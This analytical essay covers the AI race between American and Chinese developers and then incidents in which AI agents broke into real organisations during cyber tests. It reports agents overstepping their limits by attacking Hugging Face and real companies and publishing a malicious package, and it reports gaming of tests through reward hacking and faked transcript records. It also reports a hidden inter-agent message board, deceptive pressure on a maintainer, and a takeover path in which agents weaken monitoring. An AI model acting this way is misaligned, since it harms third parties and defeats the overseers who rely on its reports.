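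The measured lag also fluctuates with release dates, growing every day until a follower releases something better, then dropping suddenly. According to Epoch AI, the gap between Chinese and American models on the general index has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. Edwards and Emberson think the true gap is probably wider than it appears, because closed developers hold back their best models for a while. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese companies may also have very good private models.

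In 2026, open-weight models therefore trailed the leading models in cyber ability by roughly four months on small tasks and seven months on complete attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that this gap was now too small for restricting access to Mythos to be worthwhile. That is right for an organisation that needs two years to replace its equipment, but too strong for those that can use the delay to patch their systems.

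A model's price matters to attackers as much as the lag. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and about 88% in twenty. A gang with a cheap model can afford the extra attempts, although each one gives an alert victim another chance to notice. Retrying would not help with the last stage of ExploitBench, which Kimi K3 could not reach.

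### Would followers get there alone?

If followers keep up only because someone is ahead of them, careful developers who stop would also hold back the models that criminals use. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) makes this case with an analogy from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. He compares American companies to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it, so if the boat slows down, the skier does too.

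Chips are one of the things that rivals get from the leaders. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. China's own chip industry lacks the most advanced manufacturing machines and enough fast memory. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, and rent more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented servers there over the internet could have taken months.

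Followers also learn from published research and from knowing that something works. Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI withheld most of the details, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

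That example also supports the opposite view, because DeepSeek's engineers had to work out the missing details. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. DeepSeek is known for getting more out of fewer chips, and the whole industry can use the methods it publishes. Z.ai, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to *post-training*, the further training of a base model it already had. Those gains could reflect independent skill, but post-training is also when a company would use answers distilled from a stronger model, so Z.ai's account does not show how much of the gain was its own.

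China can make some AI progress on its own, but nobody has measured how much of a follower's speed depends on the leader. The estimate that distillation closes half the gap concerns how far behind China is, whereas the effect of a pause would depend on how fast China could move with nobody ahead.

An American pause would also end some of the help Chinese companies get from American ones, but not all of it. Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil, but they could still distil the old ones. They could keep their American chips too, and might rent more if American companies needed fewer for training. Using China's dependence on chips to slow it down requires tighter export controls, with or without a pause.

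### If the leader stops for a year

Suppose an open-weight developer is six months behind a leader who stops for twelve months. The follower catches up in six months, moving at full speed because the leader has already shown what is possible. For the remaining six months, it loses the fraction *d* of its speed that depended on having somebody ahead. It therefore finishes 6 × (1 − *d*) months ahead.

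| Dependence on the leader | Follower's position after the pause | Progress in open-weight models during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Level | 6 months' worth |
| 50% | 3 months ahead | 9 months' worth |
| 0% | 6 months ahead | 12 months' worth |

In this example, a pause never gives criminals better tools. Open-weight models would have made twelve months' worth of progress without one. If that progress depends entirely on the leaders, a pause means the models stop improving halfway through the year. If half of it does, they improve at half speed from then on, and if none of it does, criminals end up with the same tools they would have had anyway.

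Criminals' tools improve for the first six months in every case, because the follower is still catching up with what the leader had already built. Defenders keep their usual head start against those abilities, but they lose it against anything new the follower develops after catching up, since everyone then gets the best model on the same day. With 50% dependence, criminals would have weaker tools than without a pause, but defenders would have had no early warning of the last three months' worth of progress.

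The example assumes that the follower keeps publishing its weights, but it might stop because open models earn little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and one that reached the frontier could charge for access instead. Criminals would then have to use older models or misuse the new leader's service, while the Chinese government might still have access to the best model in the world.

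## Why a race lowers caution

The AI tools that criminals can get depend on how fast the leading developers improve their models and how carefully they guard them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights and vetting customers all take time. A developer that fears falling behind a rival may cut this work short, and criminals may then get a better tool sooner and with weaker safeguards.

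Critics of racing often make this case with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Their models are simple enough to check by hand, so readers can fairly easily see which assumptions lead to the conclusions.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

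Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has an advantage of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, or overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ exceeds the enmity *e*.

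With a lead of 0.1, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The leader builds less safely the more hostile it believes its rival to be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. How safely American developers build would therefore depend on how much China dreads an American victory, rather than on how much Americans dread a Chinese one. If an American president promises to dominate China, Chinese developers have a reason to take more risks, and American developers have a reason to skip precautions to stay ahead of them. Reassuring the rival would have the opposite effect.

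### Knowing too much about the competition

Armstrong and colleagues find, counterintuitively, that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams have a reason to skimp on safety when they know they are weak, or when they lead and see a rival close behind.

Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

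| What teams know | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

However, extra teams make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

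Taken literally, these results would be a reason not to publish comparisons of how many months one developer is behind another. But defenders use the same comparisons to work out how long they have to patch their systems. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so keeping rivals ignorant could raise their enmity.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, only the winner's safety matters. That assumption might be reasonable for the first superintelligence, but not for hacking tools, because a criminal can do a great deal of harm with the second-best or tenth-best AI system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no one had won a race to AGI. If losing teams can cause disasters too, a crowded race is more dangerous than the model's formulas imply.

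Another assumption of the model is that the careless team suffers from its own disaster. But when a gang uses a company's AI to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm, while the company may lose some customers and face a lawsuit. The company would therefore have a reason to spend too little on safeguards even if it had no competitors.

A third assumption is that safety work always slows a team down. Some of it clearly does, such as testing a finished AI system for months before release. Other safety work may help a company, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. In the model of the race, the less a team can gain by skimping on safety, the safer the race becomes.

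The model does not include time, so it also leaves out how speed affects research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith between the capability a developer has reached and the highest capability it knows how to handle safely. Testing can show that the developer is about to pass the safe limit, but this helps little if the developer feels unable to stop.

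Faster development also leaves less time to study each generation of models. If researchers need six months to understand a new model and its replacement arrives after three, they are only halfway through when they have to start again. Supporters of racing answer that researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can do some of the safety research. Both points have merit, but the second depends on companies assigning their AI to safety work when competition pushes them to use it to build the next model.

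Developers may also honestly disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no prospect of reaching the frontier, so fewer than 72 are relevant to this risk.

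### When racing stops being the obvious choice

Supporters of racing often describe the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, racing is each side's *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that description and change the payoffs in steps. Each row below gives one country's payoff in each situation. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

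| Assumption added | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A shared race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning alone brings less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Making a shared race more dangerous does not change the choice as long as each government still thinks that losing is worse. A country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that also races. Convincing both governments that their race is dangerous would therefore not be enough to stop it.

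The paper's third row lowers the reward for winning, on the view that the first country to reach AGI probably would not gain a decisive strategic advantage. The paper concludes that racing is then no longer dominant. This is true of strict dominance, but racing is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

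Only the last row changes that. The game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each country now does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to hold back or to race. If the numbers measured how much a country values each outcome, and not just how it ranks them, it should hold back once it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too.

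The step from 3 to 5 assumes that the two countries can limit the dangers by cooperating on safety, which is much of what critics doubt. A similar result follows if a shared race is worse than losing. The 1 in the last column would then become −1, and a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility and set it aside. People who expect a race to end in human extinction think −1 is the true payoff, while people who mainly fear Chinese rule do not.

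The authors take no position on what to do about a rival that would race whatever happens. They think no such rival exists, and that racing against a rival convinces it that restraint is hopeless, which makes it more likely to race.

### How large does the danger have to be?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for the point at which one game turns into the other. They object that Armstrong and his co-authors leave out why countries choose to invest in speed. In their own model, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*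 because of the extra danger.

If one country accelerates and the other does not, the accelerating country's chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and its loss is *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss. If it is smaller, restraint becomes stable as long as each country expects it of the other.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that a country has a 50% chance of coming first if both move at the same speed but only 30% if it is the slower one. Accelerating then gains a country 20 on average, before counting the danger it creates. If that danger sets each country back by 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If it sets each back by 30, neither gains by accelerating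 as long as the other holds back.

In this model, a country whose rival has already accelerated should always accelerate too, because the model assumes that the rival's programme has already created all of the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might be wrong. In the example, if a second accelerated programme added more than 20 to the cost, the country would do better to hold back. A second hurried developer probably does add to the danger from hostile use, because it gives thieves another set of weights to steal and attackers another service to misuse.

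In this model, only the two countries make choices. Criminals' misuse of AI to create cyberweapons or biological weapons is included in *c* as one of the costs of accelerating, whereas politicians often cite hostile use in speeches as a reason to accelerate.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI looks unlikely in the next round, because each country then has more to lose from years of hostile competition. Each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other stops holding back, but only if it can find out that this has happened. If the model is right, waiting until AGI is close makes restraint harder.

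The 2026 online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the threshold as a probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the ratio of the catastrophe's harm to the benefit of winning, so it is 50% when *k* is 1 and 1% when *k* is 99. Several heads of AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates restraint may be a stable choice.

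The essay is right that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, but the fear of losing still affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and *k* = 9, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is ten times as bad, that likelihood must be at least 81%. A government that expects defeat to mean permanent subjection may therefore race even if it accepts the mathematics.

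*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it dangerous, because rivals have strong reasons to fight over superintelligence if it would bring a decisive military advantage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of capabilities.

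All of this assumes that governments weigh their options calmly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Wang is the executive who told Trump that America must win "the AI War".

### Does removing the rules buy speed?

Governments can lower caution directly by removing safety rules. Abiri (2025), a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it fails even for a country that cares only about its own security. Removing the rules makes sense only if the country gains a lasting lead, the rules were slowing its companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall, and Abiri rejects all three claims.

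He cites the narrowing performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, as evidence against a lasting lead. These percentages can mislead, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. But even the leaders' four-to-seven-month lead in hacking is too small to justify permanently giving up a safety rule.

Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, and a review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI companies release new models every few months, so they may be more sensitive to delay than carmakers or power stations. A rule requiring a company to report break-ins barely slows it, but one requiring six months of outside testing could eliminate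 most of its lead.

If safety rules barely slow developers down, however, competition should not make them much less cautious, because they would have no reason to skip the rules. Abiri's second argument therefore weakens the case that races make developers careless, although it strengthens the case for keeping the rules. Both claims can be true only if companies and governments overestimate how much the rules slow them down, or if a few precautions cause long delays and most cause very little.

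His third argument applies most directly to criminals. A country that drops its safety rules gets more capable models a little earlier, and hostile groups get them too after the lag, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Abiri thinks cyberattacks and mass disinformation are the most pressing near-term dangers, and that only regulation can contain them. "Only" is too strong, since companies voluntarily ban attackers and withhold dangerous models, but they can stop doing so when a competitor gets close.

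### What a careful leader could do

The formulas give some support to the case for racing. In the two-team model with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that increases its lead from 0.1 to 0.3 triples its safety level from 0.2 to 0.6. With a lead of 0.5, it can be completely safe. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety.

But trying to pull ahead can also frighten the rival. If a leader doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and the rival's enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.2. The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead to be more careful. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration is, and they doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence. Even a large national lead may not help the companies that create it, because they also compete with each other. OpenAI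 could be seven months ahead of every Chinese developer but only slightly ahead of Anthropic.

A careful leader might also raise standards by example. Rivals can copy its tests and safeguards, and customers may come to expect them. Four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which may be a small example of this influence, though it still published them. The models above leave out this influence because each team chooses its safety level only to win or to avoid disaster.

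These models also leave out criminals, who aren't racing to AGI and won't slow down in return for a promise. A government that relaxes its safety rules to stay ahead of China gains nothing against a ransomware gang except whatever better defences the extra speed brings. Most of these models omit those defences too, though they count in favour of speed. The models assume that a country that holds back loses only its chance of winning, when its hospitals might also wait longer for a tool that finds their vulnerabilities.

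### What the companies have done

Anthropic changed its rules in February 2026 in a way that closely resembles the two-team model. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can reasonably answer that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Still, its caution now explicitly depends on its lead, even though people worried about AI safety founded the company.

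Several voluntary pauses followed within months of the change, which Transformer had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

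No treaty or law forced the companies to do this, and their rivals were close, so a simple model of a race would not predict it. One explanation is that the accidents made the danger concrete and showed the companies that their systems were less safe than they had thought. Another is that a short pause uses up little of their lead over Chinese developers. Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead, although it is a much larger share of any lead over another American company.

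These pauses also came after failures had already happened. Competition may let a company stop for a few weeks after an accident but still discourage the months of testing that could have prevented it. The pauses did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long, since AISI had tested the company's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

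## Attacks carried out by AI agents that nobody ordered

In the accidents that led to those pauses, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while working on tests, though nobody had told them to. Critics of building AGI argue that such agents are a new kind of attacker that would not exist if companies stopped making AI more general and more autonomous.

The usual cause is *reward hacking*. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, and sometimes the easiest way to earn the reward is one they did not intend. In an early example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Schneier (2026) calls the recent cases "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

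### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

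All the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages with its own internet connection. They found flaws that let them send requests through it. They also left each other messages there by creating folders with the text in their names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI had invited Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, to examine the records.

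Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, because the vulnerability they had to use did not allow a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved before.

Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They kept going because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

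On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited previously unknown flaws, and began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined in. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for databases and cloud services. They had already broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a base.

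Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and it told law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

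Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. Agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory during training since 12 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month. When agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, the managers who led the response did not know that agents were using it as a message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new board.

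A few agents refused to join the attack, but many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task and then took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In the fakes they saw, agents were testing, on a small scale, a way to fool the automatic scorer, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

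OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test machines. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

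OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators could not run the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to calling the inquiry independent. The investigators did have more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their report is a good source on what the agents did. It is much less informative about how training produced the behaviour, which was outside its scope.

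### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations in six of them, about one run in 23,500.

In a test environment provided by the security company Irregular, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. Its instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

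Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each of these runs, its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to get money for a phone number before it found an email provider that did not require one. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and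 Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

During an exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company had no connection to the exercise.

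The earliest of these cases dates from April, so Anthropic took roughly three months to notice it. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not detected anything either. The company stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and promised closer monitoring, including of the outside firms that provide the tests. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

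On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during a misconfigured test from Irregular, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that disclosures by two laboratories did not establish an industry pattern. But METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

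### The AI Security Institute's tests

In late July AISI ran a network-attack challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

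| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol, made by a different company, also used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

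In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said attempts sometimes came close to succeeding.

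The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because the agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, as well as finer controls on internet access.

The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the agent could solve it only by going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt does not fully explain why agents went beyond the task, since they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

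Later tests used simulated targets. In September, The Next Web reported AISI's results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

Other results for Astra are lower. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an online critique, cites an AISI rate of up to 12% when the instructions were unclear about whether the agent could use the internet. MindStudio, a software company, reports what is probably the same result as 60 of 499 runs, and says the number fell to 2 of 500 in a later configuration. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48%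 of cases, and Astra in none.

These rates differ partly because the tests used different instructions, safeguards and versions of the model. A developer can also train a model to avoid the specific failure seen in its predecessor without removing the underlying tendency. According to the online critique, OpenAI may have done this, because in simulated programming work Astra showed about half as many of the most serious problems as Sol but almost exactly as many of the milder ones. Even 2 runs in 500 is a lot for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, since 20,000 runs would produce 80 cases.

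### Were the tests to blame?

Supporters of building AGI can answer that these were faults in testing. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. That fairly describes an agent that had been told there was no internet and treated everything it found as part of the exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model carried on after recognising that its victim was real. OpenAI does not defend its agents this way and calls their behaviour misaligned.

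The deception in AISI's test is harder to judge. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, says in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* that the deception suggests Anthropic understands its models less well than it thinks. AISI is more cautious because it cannot tell when the agent was reasoning about the maintainer as a real person and when as part of a fictional exercise.

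Safeguards make an ordinary customer's agent much less likely to carry out such attacks. OpenAI found that during ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

Developers cannot always keep every safeguard on, because they have to test a model without them to learn what it can do. OpenAI's agents first left each other messages during training, before any test. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. As long as companies build more capable agents, some will run without full safeguards.

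The companies' best defence is that responsible development is meant to find such faults early. Learning in 2026 that agents cheat on impossible tasks is much better than finding out after hospitals and power companies depend on them. Anthropic found its cases by looking for them. A developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose, so judging companies by their number of disclosures would make careful ones look more dangerous than careless ones.

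Yet discovery was not always quick. AISI took three days and Anthropic roughly three months, while OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim had announced it. These are some of the best-resourced safety teams in the world. People who argue that careful developers should build AGI because somebody worse would otherwise do it usually consider only the protection those developers would provide. They also need to count the attacks that the developers' own agents carry out.

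The agents' generality matters here. Mythos 5 could publish its package because it could also read a company's instructions, register accounts and look for ways to pay for a phone number. A program that only searched code for flaws could not have done these things.

### How the harm compares with deliberate attacks

The harm so far is small. The agents in these cases broke into about half a dozen organisations, and Mythos 5's package ran on machines at some other companies. By comparison, one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters took data from roughly 200 organisations, and attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

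The difference comes mostly from what the attackers wanted. Criminals sell data or demand a ransom for it, whereas OpenAI's agents were looking for clues about a scoring program. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The incident is also evidence about what hostile users will be able to do. The agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws, and in two days went from a few exposed credentials to administrator-level access on several Hugging Face clusters. A hostile group with the same model could have done far more damage with that access. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for attacks.

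Attacks nobody ordered also take up defenders' time. To investigate a break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For five days after announcing the break-in, the company could not say publicly whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory was responsible.

### Does the danger grow with capability?

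The expected number of such attacks is roughly *N* × *p* × *s*, where *N* is the number of agents running, *p* is the chance that an agent goes out of bounds, and *s* is the chance that it then breaks into something. People who expect engineering to solve the problem mostly expect it to lower *p*. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. This is encouraging, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

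Agents can become better behaved while the total danger grows, because more capable models raise *s* and wider use raises *N*. As a made-up example, suppose that better training cuts *p* to a tenth of its present value, while agents become three times as likely to succeed and twenty times as numerous. There would then be six times as many attacks. With only twice as many agents, there would be 40% fewer attacks than now.

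The formula also assumes that agents act independently, but OpenAI's did not. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Better training might stop such a group from forming, or it might only mean that more agents have to run before one of them starts a board.

### From these incidents to loss of control

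Critics of AGI fear that future agents will do the same things and that nobody will be able to stop them. One of the outside investigators makes this argument in a personal essay. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes a path that runs as follows:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers.
2. They weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the operation.
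3. The company hands more and more of its work to these systems, including the development of the next models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the agents could then seize power by force.

In late August 2026, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She wrote that, compared with the simple cheating of half a year earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

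Several details support her. The agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI, faked some of their own records, and handed projects from agents whose runs had ended to new agents. Some put aside their own exercises to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This last behaviour matters to the loss-of-control argument, which holds that a capable agent, even one with no hatred of people, may pursue access and freedom from interference whatever its original task was, because they help with almost any goal.

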